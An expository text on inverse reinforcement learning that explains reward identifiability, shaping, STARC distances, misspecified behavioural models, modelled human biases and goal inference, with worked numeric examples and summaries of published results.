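Suppose a path leads from A through B to C, where the episode ends, and there is no discounting. Moving from A to B earns 0, and moving from B to C earns 10. Let B have a potential of 6, and A and C a potential of 0. The reward for reaching B becomes 0 + 6 − 0 = 6, and the reward for reaching C becomes 10 + 0 − 6 = 4. The total is still 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the new rewards are 5.4 and 4, and the return is 9 before and after the change.

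The potentials cancel in this way on every path, leaving only the starting state's, because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the return of every path from s falls by exactly Φ(s), so the differences in return between these paths stay the same. Adding the same constant to every reward is also a form of shaping in a task that never ends, but not in an episode that ends, because a longer route would add the constant more times.

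*Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose a push sends a ball left or right with equal probability. Giving each outcome a reward of 1 produces the same average as giving 2 for left and 0 for right. Transitions that never happen do not affect the average, so their rewards can take any value.

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which changes to the reward function demonstrations cannot reveal under each of the standard behavioural models. In their analysis, the maximum-causal-entropy tutor maximises its return plus an α-weighted bonus for varying its actions.

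| Change to the reward function | Optimal tutor | Boltzmann-rational tutor | Maximum-causal-entropy tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Undetectable | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Redistribution over next states | Undetectable | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Positive scaling | Undetectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Any other change that keeps the same actions optimal | Undetectable | Detectable | Detectable |

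The table assumes that the learner knows β or α. Doubling every reward has the same effect on a Boltzmann-rational tutor as doubling β, so a learner that does not know how reliable the tutor is cannot recover the scale of the rewards either.

An optimal tutor shows which actions are best but not by how much, so the long route in the orange-tile example gave only a minimum penalty for the tile. The learner can infer more from a Boltzmann-rational tutor's mistakes, because their frequency depends on how much reward they lose. The least informative tutor is an optimal one who always picks the same one of several equally good actions, since the learner cannot tell that the others were just as good.

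Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, counted how much a maximum-causal-entropy tutor leaves open. With n states and k actions, a reward function of the state and action consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free. In a grid of 100 cells with four actions, the policy settles 300 of the 400 numbers. The missing numbers correspond to the values of the states. For any values v that the learner cares to assume, exactly one reward function fits:

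R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where T again gives the transition probabilities. The tutor's choices depend on the immediate reward plus whatever the tutor expects to earn later, and the policy does not show how that sum divides. Economists who infer preferences from people's choices had met the same problem earlier, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result back to a paper of 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general spaces of states and actions, and adds that rewards in situations the tutor never reaches also stay open.

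A designer can always get a single answer by adding a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) imposes a normalisation that selects one function from each set that differ only by shaping. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours reward functions with a simple structure, such as those that are zero almost everywhere. These rules make results reproducible, but the designer chooses them, as with Ng and Russell's λ, so the quality of the answer depends on how good the designer's guess about the task is.

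### When the ambiguity does harm

The ambiguity does little harm if the learner acts in the same environment where it watched the tutor. Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping and redistribution. Any function that fits a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy tutor therefore ranks policies in the same order as the tutor's own function. A function that fits an optimal tutor identifies the best policies correctly but may rank the others wrongly. That could matter if a robot cannot move as the tutor did and has to use the next best option.

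Shaping does no harm in a new environment if only the *dynamics* change, meaning the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another. The potentials cancel along every path, so it doesn't matter which paths the new dynamics allow.

This is no longer true if the discount factor changes. Suppose the example also has a direct route from A to C with a reward of 5, and γ = 0.9. The tutor goes through B, because 0.9 × 10 = 9 is more than 5. If B has a potential of −40, the two rewards on the way through B become −36 and 50, and the return is still −36 + 0.9 × 50 = 9. But a learner that plans with γ = 0.8 calculates a return of only −36 + 0.8 × 50 = 4 and takes the direct route. Under the original rewards, it would have calculated 8 and gone through B.

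Redistribution can make the inferred reward wrong when the dynamics change. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid. An agent that steps right lands directly to the right, or diagonally up or down on that side, each with probability 1/3, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for each of the three landings on the right and −1 for each of those on the left. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both functions, the expected reward is 1 for a step right, −1 for a step left, and 0 for a step up or down, so the tutor behaves identically. On a dry grid, where the agent always lands where it steps, the first function still rewards going right, but the second rewards going left.

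A learner that records only a reward for each state and action can make the same kind of error with a shaped reward. In the undiscounted example, it might record a reward of 6 for the action that leads from A to B. If that action leads straight to C in the new environment, the learner still counts the 6, but it never makes the move out of B that would have subtracted 6. Correct shaping would have added nothing to a move from A to C. The learner has in effect assigned a reward to a transition that never happened in the old environment, which is a case of redistribution.

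### Distances between reward functions

Comparing two reward functions number by number does not show how much their differences matter. R and 100R are far apart but have the same optimal policies, while 0.01R and −0.01R are close together and rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's STARC distances (short for "standardised reward comparison") remove the harmless differences before measuring:

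1. Replace each reward function with a standard version, which is the same for all functions that differ only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide the standard version by its size, so that scaling drops out. (An all-zero version stays as it is.)
3. Measure the distance between the results.

One way to carry out step 1 is to choose any policy, compute the value V of each state under it, and replace each reward with the average over next states of

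R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

If the chosen policy in the direct-route example goes through B, then at γ = 0.9 both rewards along that route become 0, and the reward for the direct route becomes 5 − 9 = −4. The function with the potential of −40 gives the same three numbers, so the distance between the two functions is 0. At γ = 0.8, the reward for the direct route becomes 5 − 8 = −3 under the original function and 5 − 4 = 1 under the shaped one. Dividing by size turns these into −1 and 1. Skalse and Abate use half the straight-line distance, which here is 1, the largest possible value.

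These distances are useful because they are related to *regret*, the return an agent loses by following one policy instead of a better one. Suppose a learner improves its policy according to an inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that the STARC distance between this function and the true one sets an upper limit on the worst-case loss of true return, relative to the range of possible returns. They also prove a lower limit on this worst-case loss, so a large distance means that the learner could lose a lot of true return. An earlier distance, EPIC, has only the upper limit. Another, DARD, takes some account of the dynamics but was introduced without a proven limit on regret.

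By this measure, watching a tutor in one environment guarantees nothing about another. If the dynamics differ in even one state, the functions that fit the tutor include some whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

These are worst cases, and they may require extreme rewards when the change is small. In the example, a Boltzmann-rational tutor with γ = 0.9 reveals that going through B is worth 4 more than going directly. At γ = 0.8 that advantage shrinks by a tenth of the reward for moving from B to C, so the direct route can be better only if that reward is above 40. A learner given an upper limit of 10 on rewards will therefore go through B, but the designer again has to supply that limit.

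### Watching the tutor in several environments

A second environment can resolve the ambiguity left by the first. Suppose the learner also watches a Boltzmann-rational tutor who has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.8. From this tutor's choices, the learner infers that going through B is worth only 3 more than going directly. Lowering γ by 0.1 has reduced the advantage from 4 to 3, so the reward for moving from B to C must be 1/0.1 = 10. However, if the learner misjudges either advantage by 0.1, its estimate of this reward will be off by 1.

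Cao and colleagues prove a general version for maximum-causal-entropy tutors. Two environments that differ in their dynamics or discount factors identify the reward function up to an added constant if they are *value-distinguishing*. Write T̃ and γ̃ for the dynamics and discount factor of the second environment, and let w and w̃ be any two functions of the state. The condition is that

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′), for every s and a,

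holds only when w or w̃ is constant. Each side is a change to the reward that stays hidden in one of the environments, so the condition means that only a constant can stay hidden in both. It usually holds when the actions have varied effects, because there are then many more equations than unknowns. It fails in the example with A, B and C. The tutor never returns to A, so an equal bonus for both routes out of A would never show.

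The theorem also assumes that the two tutors share a reward function and that the learner knows both environments and both full policies. If the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, which rules out redistribution. Their result is therefore consistent with Skalse and Abate's, but it does not cover a tutor on the slippery grid whose reward depends on where each step lands.

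If the reward depends only on the state, one environment may be enough. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them, or if a chain of such links connects them. When outcomes are certain, a maximum-causal-entropy tutor reveals a state-only reward function up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. This is the further technical condition that AIRL needs, and Cao and colleagues make it more precise. The condition fails on a chessboard if the agent has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, because the agent then alternates between white and black squares. Adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of every black square doesn't change any of the agent's choices. If the agent can also wait, all the squares are linked and this ambiguity disappears.

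Amin and Singh designed a sequence of environments for an optimal tutor whose reward depends only on the state. They assume that the learner can set the effects of actions and sees the tutor's full policy in each environment. The learner starts with a knockout tournament, pairing up the states and letting the tutor choose between staying in one state and moving to the other. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so about log₂ d environments are enough to find the best of d states, and as many again to find the worst. In every other state, the tutor then chooses between staying permanently and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. With each new environment, the learner halves the range that contains the α at which the tutor is indifferent. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1 per cent, the procedure takes about 20 environments.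 Only the scale and an added constant remain undetermined, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 count as the same as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Few experimenters have such control. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the learner could only add walls to a 10 × 10 grid, where one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried inferring the rewards from one maze at a time, using 100 mazes and a range of settings for λ. Even the best combination had an error of more than 5 in its worst cell. A tutor that always walks to the most valuable cell reveals little about the others. The learner can reveal a smaller reward by building a maze where it is much closer than the largest one. Amin and Singh's algorithm always chooses the maze guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate reward functions. They prove that it needs at most a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

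The choice of environment can matter even when rewards depend on the same features everywhere. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that differ only in layout. Teaching in one produces a reward function that works in both, while teaching in the other leaves ambiguity that can make the learner fail when it changes environments. However, a reward function can transfer between environments without being completely identified. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that it will if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

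In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose environments from a fixed list when demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. The learner first works through the list in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward function. It then requests demonstrations in the environments where the tutor's behaviour would reveal most about the most uncertain parts of that estimate.

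Villin and colleagues prove that the learner's worst loss across the list shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, regardless of the list's length. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. In environments outside the list, some error may remain however long the learner watches. The main proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how reliably the tutor chooses good actions.

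## What if the tutor does not act as the learner assumes?

In the orange-tile example, the learner assumed the tutor was Boltzmann-rational, and one trip along the long route raised the probability of a costly tile from 0.5 to 0.88. Suppose instead that the tutor systematically favors the worse route, with β = −1. This tutor takes the long route with probability 0.88 if the tile costs nothing and 0.12 if it costs 4. The same trip should now lower the probability of a costly tile from 0.5 to 0.12, but the learner can't tell from the trip alone which kind of tutor made it.

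A second environment does not help when the learner wrongly assumes how the tutor acts, although it can often reduce the ambiguity that remains under a correct behavioural model, discussed in the previous section. A tutor who always seeks the lowest return behaves, in every environment, exactly like a tutor with the opposite reward function who always seeks the highest.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

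Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a tutor as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the tutor's competence, mistakes and biases. The tutor's policy is π = p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner has a perfect description of π and the environment, so more demonstrations would add no information. The learner must still infer which pair produced π.

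They prove that any reward function at all fits π. The proof is one line long: choose any R, and let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. They also single out three "degenerate" pairs that fit every policy:

- The planner ignores its input and the reward is zero everywhere. The tutor wants nothing and takes the long route anyway.
- The planner is greedy, always taking the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the tutor does in each state and 0 for anything else. The tutor is perfectly rational and wanted to do exactly what it did.
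- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the tutor does. The tutor hates every step it takes.

A learner that cannot identify R cannot fall back on a cautious policy, because no policy does tolerably well under all the candidates. Let J be the expected return of the learner's policy under some R, and let J_max and J_min be the highest and lowest returns that any policy earns under R. The policy's regret is J_max − J under R and J − J_min under −R. These add up to J_max − J_min, so at least one of them is at least half of that sum. If R is the reward function with the widest range of returns, the sum is the largest regret possible in that environment, so every policy risks at least half of the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take the bound from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues on agents that receive corrupted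 reward signals.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Impossibility results of this type often lose their force once the learner prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this one does not. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument has three steps:

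1. Any pair that fits π contains all the information needed to produce π, because a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So π is hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it.
2. A short addition to a program for π turns it into a program for any of the three degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.

The same reasoning applies to the pair (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. This pair produces the same policy as the true pair (p, R), and a program that describes it is only a few symbols longer.

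Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits, as do the three degenerate pairs, but they prove the simplicity results only for programming languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as negation or a search for the largest value. They argue that any reasonable language can, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition, and one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description.

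They also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this with evidence about how much detail a believable account of human irrationality needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full planner has to specify the strength of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and in another study some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Choosing between these judgements adds information that is not in the policy.

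The conjecture matters less than it may seem, because the mirror image alone is enough to cause trouble. Even if the true pair were the simplest, its opposite would be only a few bits longer. A small difference in length could still affect the result, since under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, ten bits give odds of about 1,000 to 1. But which pair is shorter depends on the language, so the learner would be deciding whether people like or dislike pain on the basis of a programming convention.

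Changing the measure of simplicity does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the argument still holds, with some adjustments, if the measure also counts a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but allow others that divide the complexity just as arbitrarily.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

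Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions* about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it cannot derive these assumptions from observation. They compare this to David Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be only from what is.

People infer each other's wants all the time, and often agree on them, which seems to count against Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do this, but point out that the theorem applies to people too. If people succeed, they must already share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. People's success does show that a workable set of assumptions exists and that a human brain can hold it.

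Another reply is that people's biases may reflect the best use of limited computation rather than failures, in which case a theory of efficient thinking would supply the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this approach looks extremely difficult in practice. It also assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few modest assumptions are enough to infer a tutor's rewards. They assumed that a tutor plans the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one method, the learner knows the tutor's reward function for some tasks, uses those tasks to train a neural network that imitates the tutor's planning, and then infers the rewards in the remaining tasks. In the other method, the learner knows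 none of the rewards but assumes that the tutor is close to optimal. It trains the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

The 12 simulated tutors moved around 14 × 14 grids. Some were optimal, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged risks, and half of the 12 also had random noise in their choices. The learner received 8,000 policies from each tutor and, in the first method, the rewards behind 7,000 of them. Its score was the true reward it could earn by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

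| Learner's approach | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal tutor | 67.0 |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational tutor | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Start from an optimal planner, then learn both | 86.4 |
| Learn both with no starting point | 2.6 |

In the last row, the learner had no assumption to constrain the planner and found rewards that were almost useless, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

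Shah and colleagues were cautious about the gains in the middle rows, because their network only approximates planning. An exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour, used in place of the network, scored 98 for an optimal tutor, against 87 for the method with known rewards. They concluded that approximating the planning lowered the score more than learning the bias raised it. But the exact planner scored only 9 for the noisy, Boltzmann-rational tutor and averaged 72 over all 12 tutors, so it was the better choice only when the tutor made few random errors.

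These results also bear on the reply that human values are predictable because they have structure. People mostly want food, safety and company, so a learner that has grasped what one person wants can predict a good deal about another. But this structure does not identify the true reward function, because −R has exactly the same structure as R and, with the mirror-image planner, predicts exactly the same behaviour. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the learner with no starting point was the best at predicting what an optimal tutor would do on new grids, with 72 per cent of actions correct against 64 per cent for the learner that started from an optimal planner. Yet its inferred rewards earned almost nothing.

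If the learner is told that people seek food and avoid injury, it may be able to infer much of the rest of their reward function from regularities in their behaviour. This supports the hope, shared by Armstrong and Mindermann, that a few normative assumptions will be enough, but the learner still needs those assumptions.

The learner might also examine how the tutor reaches decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money, and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. These motives lead to the same action through different calculations, so an observer who could read her algorithm might tell which she has. The observer would need to know what the algorithm's variables stand for, which is itself a hard problem in a human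 brain.

### How far the tutor may depart from the model

Every learner has to assume something about its tutor. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward function misleads, for the three standard behavioural models and given unlimited data. They judge the inferred reward function in two ways, by whether it makes the same policies optimal as the true one and by whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

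| Learner's model | Departures that leave the best policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any tutor who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A Boltzmann-rational tutor with a different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A maximum-causal-entropy tutor with a different α |
| Optimal | None | None (the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right) |

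The Boltzmann model is the most robust to wrong assumptions about the tutor. Suppose a tutor takes the better route on 60 per cent of trips, however much better it is. A learner that assumes β = 1 will infer that the long route is better by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and so that the tile's penalty is 2.4. The true penalty could be anything above 2, but the learner still prefers the right route. The learner infers the wrong preference when the tutor takes an inferior action most often, which tends to happen when the tutor has a systematic bias.

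The optimality model does not allow for suboptimal demonstrations, which is a problem for methods that require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a margin. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeats a 2010 criticism of these methods, that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the designer's features always leave out something the tutor cared about.

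An error in β is harmless only in the environment where the learner watched the tutor. Suppose the tile costs 6 and the tutor has β = 0.5, while the learner assumes β = 1 and knows that each step costs 1. The learner then infers a tile cost of 4. It correctly prefers the detour on this map, but on one where the detour takes five extra steps, it will cross a tile that the tutor would avoid.

None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount factor or the dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, used their STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one. Even an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor or the dynamics can lead to a distance of about 0.5, at which point the two functions are almost unrelated. This is a concern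 for inferring human preferences, because published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

In the previous section's example with A, B and C, the tutor's choices with γ = 0.9 show that the route through B is worth 4 more than the direct one. A learner that believes γ is 0.8 could explain this with a reward of 44 for reaching B, −50 for moving on to C and 0 for the direct route, since 44 − 0.8 × 50 = 4. At the tutor's real discount factor, those rewards would make the direct route better, because the route through B would be worth 44 − 45 = −1. But if the learner keeps planning with 0.8 in the same environment, it still goes through B. The mistake causes problems when someone takes the rewards as a description of what the tutor wants, or uses them elsewhere. As with changes of environment, a limit of 10 on the size of each reward would rule out this explanation.

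Small errors about the tutor's policy can be even worse. Skalse and Abate prove that under any continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, two almost identical policies can come from reward functions whose STARC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. For example, a Boltzmann-rational tutor takes the long route 50.1 per cent of the time if the tile's penalty is 2.004, and 49.9 per cent of the time if it is 1.996. These two tutors prefer opposite routes, but no realistic number of demonstrations would reliably distinguish them. A learner that confused them would lose only 0.004 in reward; the STARC distance is large because it ignores the scale of the rewards. The theorem is therefore more a limit on what can be guaranteed than a prediction of typical losses, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions or using a weaker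 distance may make their results less severe.

In 2026, Villin and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result under stronger assumptions. They extended their analysis of learners that choose their environments to tutors who act as if they had a reward function close to the true one, including people who are slightly mistaken about the task or who make random errors more or less often than the learner expects. They prove that the learned reward transfers about as well as the tutor performs. The remaining loss is the tutor's own shortfall, which more demonstrations cannot remove. If the only mistake is in β, the shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mistake causes very little loss.

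### Modelling known biases

Putting known human biases into the behavioural model can reduce the mismatch. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

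In an example from Evans and colleagues, an agent looks for lunch in a small town. A "naive" agent does not foresee that its preferences will change. It takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A "sophisticated" agent expects the temptation and takes a longer path to avoid the shop. Their program computes the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, given the agent's movements.

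From three episodes in which an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, the program inferred a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 per cent (±7 points) thought the agent preferred the café. That is not a clear majority, but it suggests that people don't simply count choices.

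The explanations people gave are better evidence. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the agent was well informed and had seen it favour the café before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. In another, 71 people without this information wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open, or simply preferring one shop over another. The program's three highest-ranked explanations were the same as theirs. These experiments show that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, which is useful if people's shared assumptions are the ones a learner needs. They can't show that the inferred preferences are correct, because the agents were invented.

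Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, covered a wider range of biases by simulation. A rational agent can compute the value of each state by repeating the calculation

V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the maximum is over actions and the sum over next states. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by changing one part of it.

| Bias | Change to the calculation |
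|---|---|
| Random error | A weighted average over actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem even more likely |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good or bad outcomes seem more likely than they are |
| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than equal gains |
| Duration neglect | The most intense moment counts, not the sum |
| Short-sightedness | Later rewards shrink faster, or planning stops after a few steps |

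They then let a Bayesian learner infer the rewards from simulated behaviour in 20 random environments, a small grid and a driving simulator. A learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality could do worse than one that ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. In the grid, for instance, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because it cannot see a larger one further away, and the learner concludes that the larger one is worth little. A learner that assumed the right type of bias often did much better, even if it assumed the wrong strength.

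More surprisingly, they found that a biased tutor can teach the learner more than a rational one, provided that the learner models the bias correctly. In the random environments, every bias except loss aversion had this effect for at least one strength. In the driving task, the tutor had one of four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. Planning only three steps ahead instead of seven made the driver's behaviour depend more on the reward function. The seven-step driver merged in much the same way under all four, and the learner's uncertainty fell only from 1.386 to 1.383. The three-step driver sometimes left the road to overtake, but only when speed mattered enough, and the learner's uncertainty fell to 0.690.

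This benefit requires an accurate model of the tutor, and every tutor here was simulated with a single known bias. Assuming the wrong bias can also mislead the learner. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who underestimates the work a paper needs, starting a month early because he expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that attributes the late nights to hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

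### Options the tutor did not have

A learner can also be right about how the tutor chooses but wrong about which options the tutor considered. If the tutor in the tile example did not know about the short route, taking the long one would give no information about the tile, and the learner should keep the probability of a high cost at 0.5. A learner that assumes the tutor knew both routes raises it to 0.88.

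Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in bright packaging because it is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger bag infers that they prefer to pay more for fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on four grids containing lava, with 24 cases for each of five kinds of mismatch. They measured how much less return the learner got than one that knew the tutor's real options. The median loss was zero for every kind, so most errors did not change the learner's behaviour much. When the tutor's and learner's lists of options both included the best demonstration and one list contained the other, the average effect was tiny, with a loss of 0.04 if the learner's list was too short and a gain of 0.04 if it was too long. They prove that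 such effects cancel out on average if the tutor would choose the same demonstration from either list and each mismatch is as likely as its reverse.

One kind of mismatch was far worse, with an average loss of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. In this kind, the learner's list included the best demonstration, which was not available to the tutor, and left out some of the tutor's poor options. In one case the tutor had only bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative the learner considered was shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the tutor preferred long routes through lava.

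Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers should list too many options rather than too few, so that the tutor's choice is less likely to look like the worst one. This won't always work, since the robot's mistake about the peanuts came from a list that was too long. Freedman and colleagues also chose most of the option lists at random. In their one test with a more realistic bias, the tutor considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The learner assumed that the tutor had rejected that route, and lost 0.67.

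A tutor's options may also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on human biases, including methods that learn the bias from data, assumes that the tutor's policy stays fixed. The paper studies how to infer the reward function of a tutor who is still learning. Some earlier work on assisting a learning person required that person to be noisily optimal or greedy, but this paper does not. When the tutor is still learning, the order of the demonstrations matters. If a tutor takes the long route for a week and the short one from then on, the early trips may show only that the tutor had not yet found the short route.

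## How does the inference change when the unknown is a goal?

A learner that looks only for goals has far fewer explanations to choose from. If the tutor in the row of five cells wanted the red block in one particular cell, the learner has five goals to consider, whereas a reward function for the same cells consists of five numbers that could each take any value. The inference is the same as in Bayesian IRL, except that the learner assigns a probability to each goal instead of each reward function.

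### From a goal to a posterior

The simplest way to turn a goal into a reward function is to give a reward of 1 when the agent meets the goal and 0 otherwise. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines goal-based rewards slightly more broadly, as rewards that are non-zero only in goal states. As in the row of cells, the episode ends on success and discounting favours the shortest route. Another option is to penalise the agent for every step until it meets the goal, which also favours short routes and allows larger penalties for some steps than others.

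The learner also has to know how a tutor with each goal would act. It can compute a separate policy for every goal or train one *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), which takes the goal g as an extra input. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) trains such a policy on goals that gradually become longer and harder. Failed attempts are useful training data because an agent that aims for cell 4 and ends up in cell 3 has still shown how to reach cell 3. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes earlier work that trains on past trajectories in this way.

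Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, derive the probability of a goal from such a policy. A demonstration d consists of states s₁, …, sₙ and actions a₁, …, aₙ. Its probability under the goal g is

P(d | g) = Π π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g) T(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ),

where T is the probability that an action leads to the next state. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues assume that outcomes are certain, so T is always 1. Even when outcomes are random, T is the same for every goal and cancels when the learner compares them. Bayes' theorem then gives

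P(g | d) ∝ P(g) Π π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g).

The learner multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probabilities of the tutor's actions under that goal, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a tutor starts in the lower left corner of a grid. Goal A is in the upper right corner and goal B is in the lower right, and the learner considers them equally likely. A tutor heading for A can start by going right or up, so it takes each step with probability 0.5. A tutor heading for B should go straight along the bottom, so it steps right with probability 0.9 and mistakenly steps up with probability 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume these probabilities are the same in every cell. The tutor goes right, then up twice.

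| Steps seen | Product under A | Product under B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Right, up | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Right, up, up | 0.125 | 0.009 | 0.93 |

The first step is on a shortest route to each goal, but it lowers the odds of A, because a tutor heading for A would have gone up half the time. Each later step up multiplies the odds of A by 0.5/0.1 = 5.

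The learner seldom knows the tutor's policy. In Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' method, the learner uses its own policy to compute how likely it would have been to take the demonstrated actions for each goal. This works only if the learner has some skill and acts roughly as the tutor does. A beginner whose policy is the same for every goal would learn nothing about the tutor's goal, because the demonstrated actions would be equally likely for each one.

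### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared this kind of inference with people's judgements. *Inverse planning* means inferring an agent's goal from its actions, using a model of how it plans. In their model, the agent is Boltzmann-rational and receives a penalty of 1 for each straight step and √2 for each diagonal step until it reaches its goal.

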